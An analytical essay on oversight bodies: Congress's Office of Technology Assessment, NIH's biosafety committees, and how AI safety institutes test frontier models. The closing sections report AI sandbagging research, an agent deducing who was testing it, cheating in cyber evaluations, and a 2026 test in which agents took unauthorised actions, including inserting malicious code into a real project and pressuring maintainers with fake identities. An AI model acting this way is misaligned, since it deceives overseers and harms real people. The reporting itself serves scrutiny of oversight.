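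Keiper says that the 1988 study gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling back the programme. By that account, people with power over the budget used the study's finding. But many of them already opposed missile defence, and it is hard to tell whether the study changed a decision or only helped them justify one they would have made anyway. OTA's opponents and supporters both had an incentive to exaggerate its effect.

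### What else OTA can take credit for

OTA's own claims don't help much in judging its impact. In *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, OTA took credit for influencing "many items of legislation" but named none. The 1993 reviewers deliberately left impact out of their assessment. Surveys found that most congressional staff considered the reports useful, but people can find a report useful without doing anything differently.

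Keiper matches OTA reports to laws on lie detectors, displaced workers, the trucking industry, defence spending after the Cold War and preventive health care, though he says only that they "correlate". A list of laws cannot include bills that Congress dropped because of an OTA report.

Keiper's most concrete example is a 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's plan to spend over $1 billion on new computers. OTA judged the equipment sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would improve service. Congress worked from OTA's options and, he says, saved several hundred million dollars. If so, the report saved about as much as OTA cost in a decade. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had already noticed problems with the plan, so OTA should share the credit. Still, unlike in the polygraph case, Congress was deciding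 about the same programme that OTA had studied and had OTA's options in front of it.

### Complaints about slow and redundant reports

The most common complaint, from supporters as well as critics, was that OTA took too long. According to the 1993 review, its full reports took an average of 24 months. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that requested a report in the first month could expect it as that Congress ended. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were supposed to inform.

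OTA's defenders replied that it mostly worked on problems that would come back. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, called these "termites in the basement" rather than a wolf at the door. The 1993 reviewers reported that several laws clearly showed the influence of OTA reports published about five years before the laws passed. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress went looking for OTA's 1993 studies of weapons of mass destruction, according to another former staff member. The defenders also pointed out that OTA gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way, and that committees sometimes asked too late.

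These replies are fair, but they don't help a committee that must act on a bill soon. Several congressional staff told the 1993 reviewers that they would have liked a more modest study sooner, with options included. The polygraph memorandum shows that OTA could deliver one in nine months when the question was narrow and the research already existed. OTA also produced a few good full reports quickly, such as one on exploring the Moon and Mars, under experienced directors who knew something about the subject. It could probably have done more of its work this way, although one outside expert warned that short studies would take people away from the long-term thinking that no other federal office did.

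Critics also said that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, said in 1979 that he often heard this from colleagues, along with the charge that most OTA studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". When Congress was about to stop OTA's funding, Senator Connie Mack complained in the Los Angeles Times (1995) that OTA produced already public information that the GAO or the Congressional Research Service could collect. The head of the GAO replied that taking on OTA's work was "not too feasible" while the GAO faced severe cuts of its own.

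OTA also differed in kind from the National Academies. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the Academies generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, whereas many legislators want to see the options and choose for themselves. From 2002 to 2019 the GAO published sixteen technology assessments, fewer than the number of reports OTA used to publish in a year. This mostly supports OTA's defenders, because it suggests that other agencies had not been doing the same work, though it could also mean that Congress felt no great need for it.

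Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who had voted to keep OTA, leaned towards that less flattering explanation. Chairing the hearing published as the House Committee on Science's *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006), he said that Congress still had plenty of advice and that the problem was "not listening to it". He thought much of the grief over OTA was really about the decisions Congress made. If he was right, faster reports would have helped only the members who wanted to know the answer.

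### Neutrality as a way to serve many masters

Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that whether experts become partisan depends on how the institution they serve distributes power, and not simply on how close they are to politicians, as political scientists often assume. An adviser with one master can gain by showing loyalty. OTA had to satisfy two parties, two chambers and many committees, any of which might control its budget or its Board in a few years. Taking sides would have pleased some of them and made enemies of the others. On this account, OTA stayed neutral in order to survive, and its staff had good reason to keep their political opinions out of the reports.

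OTA's history fits this fairly well. Its reputation for partisanship was worst when Board members could place their own people on the staff and one senator seemed to dominate the agency. Both parties came to trust it more after Peterson ended that practice and Gibbons succeeded him in 1979. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The project attributed this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues", according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

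OTA also went further than the law required by insisting on minority consent for requests and usually avoiding recommendations. One of its programme managers told the 1993 reviewers that objectivity was "our market niche", which suggests that objectivity was partly a strategy.

A simpler explanation is that OTA hired careful people who tried to be fair. Most of the evidence fits both accounts, since a fair-minded analyst and a cautious one would each want a balanced panel. The two accounts differ when an honest answer is bound to anger one of OTA's masters, as it was on missile defence. In 1984 Republicans held the White House and the Senate, and Gibbons could have disowned a contractor's paper that had skipped the usual process. He stood by it, and OTA went on to publish two more discouraging reports. So professional judgement seems to have mattered too, at least when the staff were confident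 of the physics. The improvement after 1977 is also ambiguous, because OTA got new directors and new hiring rules at the same time.

Bimber's account depends on OTA having looked neutral to the members of Congress it served, which is hard to measure. The 1993 reviewers found lapses of objectivity in seven of the eighteen reports they examined, including one so one-sided that it invited a charge of outright advocacy. They rarely saw options for reducing the federal government's role, and this could make OTA look biased to conservatives even if the bias was unintended. Four former congressional staff members, from both parties, independently judged ten of the same reports. Each group found lapses in five of the ten, but only two reports were on both lists. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would probably have agreed on two or three.

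The sample is small, but it suggests that readers had no shared standard for detecting bias. OTA's reputation may have depended more on its visible routine of bipartisan requests, mixed panels and Board approval than on the wording of its reports. That would help explain why the 1984 missile defence paper, which lacked much of this routine, was so easy to attack.

The strategy also left OTA with few committed supporters. It answered to more people than an executive agency does, but most of them were committee leaders or members of its own Board. Because its reports took no side, they gave no one a political victory to be grateful for. Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, observed that OTA's contribution to making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of Congress's other support agencies. Congress could pass any bill without asking OTA first, and when a new majority looked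 for cuts in 1995, many of its members hardly knew the office existed.

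## How biosafety committees set rules through research funding

Congress was free to ignore OTA's advice. The advice of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) carried more weight. NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories, but it funded much of American biology and could make following the committee's advice a condition of its grants.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA along with its own as it multiplies.

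### From a moratorium to a condition of funding

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford worked out how to put foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that a strain carrying tumour virus genes might settle in a laboratory worker. On 26 July 1974 Berg and a group of prominent colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Berg's group asked only for caution with ordinary animal DNA. It also called for a meeting on the hazards, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference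 centre in California.

The scientists at Asilomar could not measure the danger without doing some of the experiments they were worried about. *Trust in Science* quotes one of them, Philippe Kourilsky, describing the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". The meeting decided to let most work resume behind barriers. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, it adopted two principles: scientists should design containment into an experiment from the start, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because estimates change, accepting the second principle meant agreeing in advance that the rules would change too.

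On 23 June 1976 NIH issued the NIH Guidelines, which turned Asilomar's recommendations into detailed rules. Ignoring them was not illegal, but an institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them, and NIH soon extended the condition to all such research at that institution, whoever paid for it. NIH could demand changes from institutions that fell short and, at least in theory, cut off their funding, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*. Other federal agencies also adopted the Guidelines, and *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* credits them with influencing private companies.

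This route let NIH put rules in place less than two years after Berg's letter and amend them without a vote in Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a slower but stronger alternative, an independent commission with power to regulate genetic engineering. The historian Susan Wright told Undark that scientific organizations rallied to defeat his bill.

The objection that NIH was both promoting and policing genetics research came up almost at once. At a packed city council hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 about a new genetics laboratory at Harvard, councillor David Clem complained that the city was trusting "one agency with a vested interest" to do both. Cambridge then passed its own regulations, which made NIH's standards legally binding within the city, but few other places did the same.

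### Matching containment to risk

The 1976 Guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment outright and assigned each of the others a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good safety practices, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks like those built for the deadliest germs. Laboratories now use a similar scale of biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Biological containment meant using a host that would die outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2, scientists had to add enough genetic defects that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers could sometimes work in a less secure laboratory if they used a weaker bacterium.

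At first, NIH made most of the judgements centrally. RAC advised NIH's director on which experiments belonged at which level, whether a new host was weak enough, and when to allow an exception. NIH published proposed changes and took comments before the director decided. In a 1978 revision, NIH handed much of the case-by-case review to the institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), and RAC concentrated on new kinds of experiment and on the rules themselves. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, an IBC must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the local community.

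A single national committee could not have read every proposal from hundreds of institutions, and local reviewers can inspect the laboratory in person. But they also have to judge their colleagues. Zach Adelman, a geneticist who chaired the institutional biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that proposals ran to 50 or 100 pages. He assigned each one to members who knew the subject, or found a reviewer at another university if nobody did. The committee then considered the researcher's experience, training and laboratory space. Adelman was seeking tenure at the time, so he sometimes had to tell senior scientists that their work wasn't good enough while he needed senior colleagues to approve his promotion. He still concluded that these committees can work if the chair is committed and the university supports them.

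### How the rules for one experiment loosened

In a "shotgun" experiment, a scientist cuts up all of an animal's DNA, puts the random fragments into bacteria, and searches for the gene of interest. In 1976 people worried that some fragments might contain a dormant tumour virus. A virus from a close relative of humans seemed most likely to infect humans, so shotgun experiments with primate DNA faced some of the strictest rules of any permitted work. They required P4 containment with an EK2 host, or P3 containment with a host whose weakness had also been confirmed in tests on animals and people.

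NIH lowered these requirements in the 1978 revision. In 1980 it allowed most experiments in E. coli K-12, including these, at P1, the lowest level. By 1982 it had exempted most of them from the Guidelines, so an experiment that had required a near-maximum-security facility six years earlier could be done at an ordinary laboratory bench.

Several kinds of evidence supported the change. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and had largely lost the ability to colonize the human gut. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium would seldom make a working protein from a random fragment of animal DNA.

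NIH scientists also tested directly whether bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. The mice did not become infected.

Critics were not fully satisfied. Some injected preparations of the recombinant DNA did infect mice, and a test of one virus couldn't settle every question. Wright argued that the Falmouth meeting had resolved the easiest question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, but left more doubt about whether it could harm an individual laboratory worker. The timing was also slightly awkward, because the first big relaxation of the rules took effect in January 1979, two months before the mouse results were published. NIH presumably knew by then what its own scientists had found.

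On the whole, though, the evidence was good for this experiment, and later experience was consistent with it. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes RAC's original work as winding down by 1982 because laboratory research with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. GAO's 1987 survey for Congress, *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, found that only about a sixth of the research the Guidelines had originally covered still needed a committee's approval in advance.

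### Research that NIH's money did not reach

A company that took no NIH grants did not have to follow the Guidelines unless a local government or another agency required it to. GAO estimated that about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had voluntarily registered a committee with NIH.

The companies that registered took the rules seriously and often did more than public institutions. About 66% of them monitored their workers' health, compared with 30% of public institutions, and half had adopted stricter guidelines than NIH required, compared with a fifth of public institutions. But careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so these figures are weak evidence about the half that did not register. The pattern may also have changed. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports on a more recent survey about research that could be misused to cause harm, in which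 for-profit institutions were less likely than others to review experiments beyond what policy required.

Committees also missed work that the Guidelines did cover. GAO surveyed the chairs of all 312 registered committees and got 261 replies. Of the chairs at public institutions, 35% thought it at least somewhat likely that researchers were doing experiments that the committee should have reviewed but didn't know about. GAO then compared the replies with an earlier study that had found 25 universities where someone was considering releasing engineered organisms outdoors. At 16 of them, the chair reported having reviewed no such proposal and expecting none in the next two years. Some of those plans had probably lapsed, but the chair at Montana State University was wrong.

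In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, injected altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to test them against Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him he needed its approval first. He wrote to the university's biosafety committee almost a month after he had started. The university had set up that committee only in December 1986, although its scientists had worked with recombinant DNA for years. Newspapers quoted Strobel as calling his action "civil disobedience", and he later said he had spoken in anger and been wrong.

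The university's president reprimanded him, and EPA told him to get committee review and a co-sponsor for any future application. The committee's chair was disappointed that the penalties were so light. An EPA official conceded that they were mild but said the agency could do nothing more. The committee eventually decided that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA, so the NIH Guidelines didn't apply and EPA's regulations did. The light penalties are therefore hard to blame on the lack of a law, since EPA had legal powers and achieved little more than a funder would have.

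### Adverse events that nobody told NIH about

As its laboratory work shrank, RAC began preparing in 1983 to review gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients, often using a disabled virus to carry them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal authority over these trials, and in 1997 NIH gave up its role in approving them. RAC continued to discuss new kinds of trials publicly, and researchers still had to report serious adverse events to NIH.

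Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a liver disease, when he joined a gene-therapy trial in 1999. He died four days after doctors infused the gene-carrying virus into an artery leading to his liver. The virus set off a far stronger immune reaction than in other patients, and his organs failed. Two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. *Raising Gene Therapy for Unmet Medical Needs in Japan* adds that Gelsinger did not meet the trial's entry criteria and that nobody had told him about the danger seen in monkeys. It therefore attributes his death more to broken research rules than to gene therapy itself.

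NIH then looked at other trials that used the same type of virus. According to the usual figures, researchers had seen 691 serious adverse events but had reported only 39 of them, about 6%, to NIH as required. The unreported events were not necessarily caused by gene therapy, since a serious adverse event is any grave medical problem in a participant and many participants were already very ill. Nor were they necessarily hidden, since some may have been reported to FDA, which had its own system. But RAC's particular advantage was that it could compare trials and discuss them publicly, and it could hardly spot patterns across trials with so few reports.

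Like the containment rules, the reporting duty depended on funding, and it had the same weakness. A researcher who failed to report faced only a remote chance that NIH would act, and NIH could not easily tell that a report was missing. The authorities did tighten the rules in response to bad evidence, but only after a death. *Small populations, big impact* calls Gelsinger's death a turning point that led to more oversight and stricter requirements for trials.

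### Committees that did not meet

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, wrote to 390 biosafety committees and asked for their minutes. The Guidelines required institutions to give their minutes to anyone who asked. Many refused. Others had nothing to send, and Hammond began to suspect some committees existed only on paper.

Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave a House subcommittee a long list of examples. According to him, Utah State University's committee had approved at least 48 projects before it ever met. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a laboratory where scientists had reconstructed genes of the 1918 influenza virus, but it had not reviewed those experiments and apparently held its first meeting in 2006. The company AlphaVax had sent researchers memos saying its committee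 "met and reviewed" their work on days when it did not meet.

Hammond also tried to measure the problem. He chose 100 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories, the second-highest biosafety level, and compared their minutes with public lists of federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory.

| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Review of all the relevant grants | 2 |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 |
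| Review of fewer than half, but at least one | 28 |
| Review of none | 27 |
| No relevant grants on the public lists | 32 |

The headline figure of 2% is somewhat unfair, because the last group of institutions had nothing to check. Among the other 68, 55 had minutes that covered less than half of the relevant work, if any. Hammond's group was campaigning against the growth of these laboratories, and it decided for itself which grants needed BSL-3. Poor minutes also don't prove that nobody reviewed an experiment. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reported that another of the group's surveys found "adequate" public oversight at fewer than 5% of 439 committees. That survey measured how the committees handled requests for information, not how safely their scientists worked.

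According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), committees and NIH officials replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines that were open to several interpretations. This may explain some of the missing minutes, but it is a poor explanation for a committee that has never met.

Other researchers found similar problems. A team surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and Undark reports that many of those that replied were failing to train their members or letting a few people approve work without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Margaret Race, an ecologist, told a Stanford audience that data from hundreds of institutions showed "serious ongoing problems", according to CISAC's *Institutional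 Biosafety Committees* (2008). Race had helped Hammond present his figures, so her statement is not fully independent evidence.

NIH rarely discovered such failures by itself. It regularly required only a list of each committee's members and their résumés. When Hammond complained about the Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, NIH asked questions, and the institute admitted that nine projects had gone without proper review. Its committee reviewed them after the fact, and NIH declared the matter closed. In November 2006 Hammond complained about 40 companies that had refused to provide minutes. Eight of them produced some, and 17 withdrew their committees from NIH's register. Hammond could find no case in which NIH had suspended an institution's funding over its biosafety committee.

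NIH sometimes intervened. In 2007, it decided that Virginia Tech's biosafety committee was not working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder".

A hypothetical example suggests why the threat of losing funding had so little effect. If a university receives $200 million a year from NIH and has a one in 100,000 chance each year of losing it over a dormant committee, its expected loss is $2,000 a year. Companies that hire an outside firm to run a committee pay around $6,000 a year, according to Undark, so even the cheapest real committee costs more than the expected loss from not having one. Cutting off a whole university would stop cancer research and put hundreds of people out of work because of a paperwork failure in one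 building, so NIH is very unlikely to do it, and universities know this. A modest fine would have been a more believable threat, but NIH had no power to impose one.

### The end of RAC and the rules of 2025 and 2026

By 2014 RAC was choosing as few as 20% of gene-therapy proposals for public discussion, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a body of independent medical experts, whether it still needed the committee. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) concluded that RAC should review an individual trial only if other reviewers could not do so properly and the trial involved something new to human patients, safety data from an untested kind of animal or laboratory model, or possible toxic effects that few people knew about. NIH's director could make an exception for trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

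The Institute tested its criteria on recent cases. One was a trial that would inject a virus carrying a new gene into the spinal fluid of children with a fatal nerve disease. RAC had chosen the trial for discussion, and it would still have qualified under them because nobody had tried that gene or that route before. The Institute also objected to RAC both selecting and reviewing trials, which it thought made the committee "self-perpetuating". It wanted NIH's director to select them instead.

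NIH adopted most of this in 2016. In 2019 it ended its separate review and reporting system for gene therapy and replaced RAC with a committee on emerging technologies in general. The Institute had wanted NIH to keep registering every trial and to maintain a public database. FDA had the legal power and expertise to judge safety, so patients probably lost little protection. But FDA keeps much of what companies submit confidential, and the public lost a place to hear experts argue about a trial before it began.

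The IBCs continued after RAC ended, and secrecy remained a problem. When Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes, it had received none after six weeks. Four eventually sent them, and a fifth was ready to send them after nearly five months. In 2025 NIH began requiring committees to post their minutes online, so people can learn which committees meet without faxing requests, which once took 390 letters. Hospital groups such as Allegheny Health Network now post theirs, and its *IBC Meeting Minutes* has entries from 2025 onwards.

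NIH also began a wider revision of its biosafety rules in September 2025. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August with comments due by 19 October, sets out a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. It would cover research with any biological hazard to human health, including naturally occurring germs and toxins, but not genetically modified plants, which the current Guidelines cover. The policy would still work through funding, and an institution with any NIH money would have to apply it to all its research involving such hazards.

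The draft is stricter than the current Guidelines in some ways and looser in others, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). A senior official at each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance every four years, and NIH would have to approve it. Institutions would have to use standard forms for minutes and accidents, and post every accident report online, including reports of minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. But one committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee, which the current Guidelines forbid. Committees could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous germs on their own, whereas now they must ask NIH first. NIH would still make the first decision for the most dangerous germs.

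This seems a sensible response to the record. Publication takes little effort and makes an inactive committee easy to notice, and a committee that spends less time on harmless work has more time for the rest. It would not solve the enforcement problem, because NIH's only penalty would still be one it hardly ever uses. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, supported stronger committees when NIH was preparing the draft, but asked the agency to check where the new policy would duplicate or contradict existing rules.

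The White House has also used funding conditions to regulate the riskiest research. On 28 July 2026 it released a policy that restricts experiments that could make germs more dangerous, along with some research abroad (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* reports that institutions must check all their life-science research against the new criteria, not just projects that already look risky, and that a body independent of the funding agencies will take part in reviews. Violators can lose their funding. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that institutions have 180 days from the policy's release, or until late January 2027, to set up procedures.

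That independent body addresses Clem's complaint of 1976, at least for the most dangerous work, but the gap in private research remains. The government also has a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, meant to stop people from buying the parts of a deadly virus by post. It too applies only to those who take federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress would have to pass a law to cover the rest.

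### Following the evidence, or approving their own work

The history of RAC and the IBCs supports two different stories. In one, scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, accepted strict limits, tested whether the danger was real, and relaxed the rules as the results came in. In the other, scientists kept the public and Congress out, wrote rules for themselves, soon removed most of them, and didn't check whether anyone followed the rest.

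The first story fits the rules themselves fairly well. The NIH loosened them in steps, and for work in E. coli K-12 there were good scientific reasons to do so. Congress very likely would not have revised a 1976 statute as often. If lawmakers had written P4 containment for primate DNA into law, laboratories might have been stuck with it for many years.

The way compliance was checked fits the second story. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who served on Rutgers University's committee for 20 years, told Undark that lax oversight was the expected result of a programme that was "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced". GAO found in 1987 that the unaffiliated members, who were meant to bring an outside view, came most often from genetic engineering, the background that chairs valued least in them. Only one committee in its survey had an ecologist, although 45% of chairs thought ecological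 knowledge important. Scientists dominated RAC itself, but that does not show it was captured, since they may have wanted loose rules and also been right about the risk.

GAO called the safety record exemplary, and defenders often cite it. But GAO also warned that the record didn't necessarily reflect well on the committees, because many scientists thought the technique carried little risk anyway. Hammond's findings strengthen this point: if dozens of committees did nothing for years and no disaster followed, most of the work was probably safe without them. That supports the decision to loosen the rules, but it also means the committees deserve little of the credit for the safety record.

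The same reasoning doesn't extend to the most dangerous germs, because one accident could kill a great many people. If a type of accident has not happened in *n* laboratory-years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per laboratory-year (the usual 95% confidence limit). Even after 10,000 laboratory-years without an escape, the true rate could be as high as about one every 3,300 laboratory-years. That is reassuring for a weakened strain of *E. coli* but alarming for the 1918 influenza virus, so it matters a good deal whether the committee overseeing work on such a virus actually meets.

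Boston allows a rough comparison between funding conditions and law. City regulations require all research at BSL-3 or BSL-4, whoever funds it, to be approved by an independent committee convened by the public health commission. Boston University voluntarily posts all its minutes. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance there, told Undark that the local rules can slow work down and don't necessarily make anyone safer. An official at the health commission replied that its inspections give an assurance that federal oversight alone cannot. Neither cited accident rates, and serious accidents are so rare that comparing one city with the rest of the country would take a very long time to show who was right.

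## How AI safety institutes test models by agreement

The AI safety institutes can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. NIH could make biologists follow its rules because they needed its money. The companies that build frontier models don't depend on government grants, so the institutes have nothing comparable to withhold.

This arrangement dates from the AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before release. The government department behind it employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

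### One test from start to finish

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Some people suspected the company of using fear to promote the model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama", while governments wanted someone independent to check Anthropic's claims. UK AISI could check them because it had early access to the model.

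A test like this depends on a standing agreement. The institute has agreements with all the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. When terms exist only by agreement, a new administration can change them without asking the legislature.

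The developer then lets the testers use the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model will usually refuse to help with an attack, so testing only that version would reveal little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. CAISI can also test in classified environments, where its evaluators can presumably use information about real threats that a company's own staff aren't allowed to see.

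NIST's announcement sets no minimum period of access, although time affects the results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one model. Its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A company that allowed only a few days of testing might therefore get a lower score, which would make the same model look safer.

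UK AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of cyber test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to a published summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

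Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). A model that failed all ten times could still have a true success rate of around 25%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because even a failed attempt shows how far the model got. UK AISI concluded from this evidence that Mythos Preview was an improvement on earlier models, which supported Anthropic's claim, which some people had thought was exaggerated.

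The institutes share results with the developer and the government, and publish some of them. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies may take part in a test and share what they learn through a task force of national security experts. UK AISI publishes some results but withholds the details of its most dangerous test tasks, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon also shows which parts of making one are hard.

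After the tests, the company decides what to do. NIST says the American tests drive "voluntary product improvements", and the British institute can likewise only recommend changes.

### What testers do not get to see

The developer chooses which model to hand over and when. NIST's announcement mentions models with and without safeguards, but it does not guarantee testers access to the training data, the model's internal workings or records of the company's own use of the model.

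Access to a model's internal workings could matter a great deal if models begin to underperform on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried to detect this by monitoring what the model writes and by using a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. With small models, probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitoring the written output worked less well on harder tasks. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing more complex work. Testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot use probes. By the time of the *Trends Report*, the institute had found no model that sandbagged without being instructed to.

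Models can also learn about the tester. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, staff put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could behave better whenever it detects a government tester. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may give a model a higher score than its skill at the intended task would earn, though the ability to find shortcuts is also worth knowing about.

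Finally, testers may see a different version from the one people use. In 2025, UK AISI checked a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, but a developer can keep training a model after taking such a snapshot. Other companies also build tools around a model once it is on sale. On a standard set of software problems in late 2024, the best of these tools raised average success by almost 40%.

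### What the tests have found

The *Trends Report* draws on two years of tests covering more than 30 models. For most tasks, the institute ran each model ten times. These are some of the changes it measured:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
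| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

PhD holders scored 38% on the biology questions, which the institute had designed to be hard, so a score 60% higher is only about 61%. The figures for models copying themselves come from simplified versions of the steps. Models did fairly well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on another machine and stay there.

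In one study, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, that ratio would mean about 54 in 100 succeeded with a model. Writing a feasible procedure is easier than carrying it out, but the institute says novices in its internal studies also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

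Some of these figures went out of date quickly. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the institute had found that the doubling time was down to a few months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, soon after Mythos Preview. A minister who relied on the December report in June would have underestimated the danger, so a testing body needs continued access to models to keep its findings useful.

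The British and American institutes have also tested models together. In April 2024 they agreed to share research, staff and access to models. Late that year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

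CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. But NIST's index of the centre's publications lists only a handful by name, mostly of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American public therefore knows more about models whose developers never agreed to a test than about those the agreements cover.

### A test that reached real people

UK AISI tests for dangerous abilities under deliberately permissive conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that models can use the open internet and that staff turn off some safety filters. These conditions led to an accident in July 2026.

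Between 25 and 28 July the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated company networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs, or about one run in twelve. Pinsent Masons says the models responsible were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the people who had to approve it. The institute knew of no resulting harm but called it a serious security incident.

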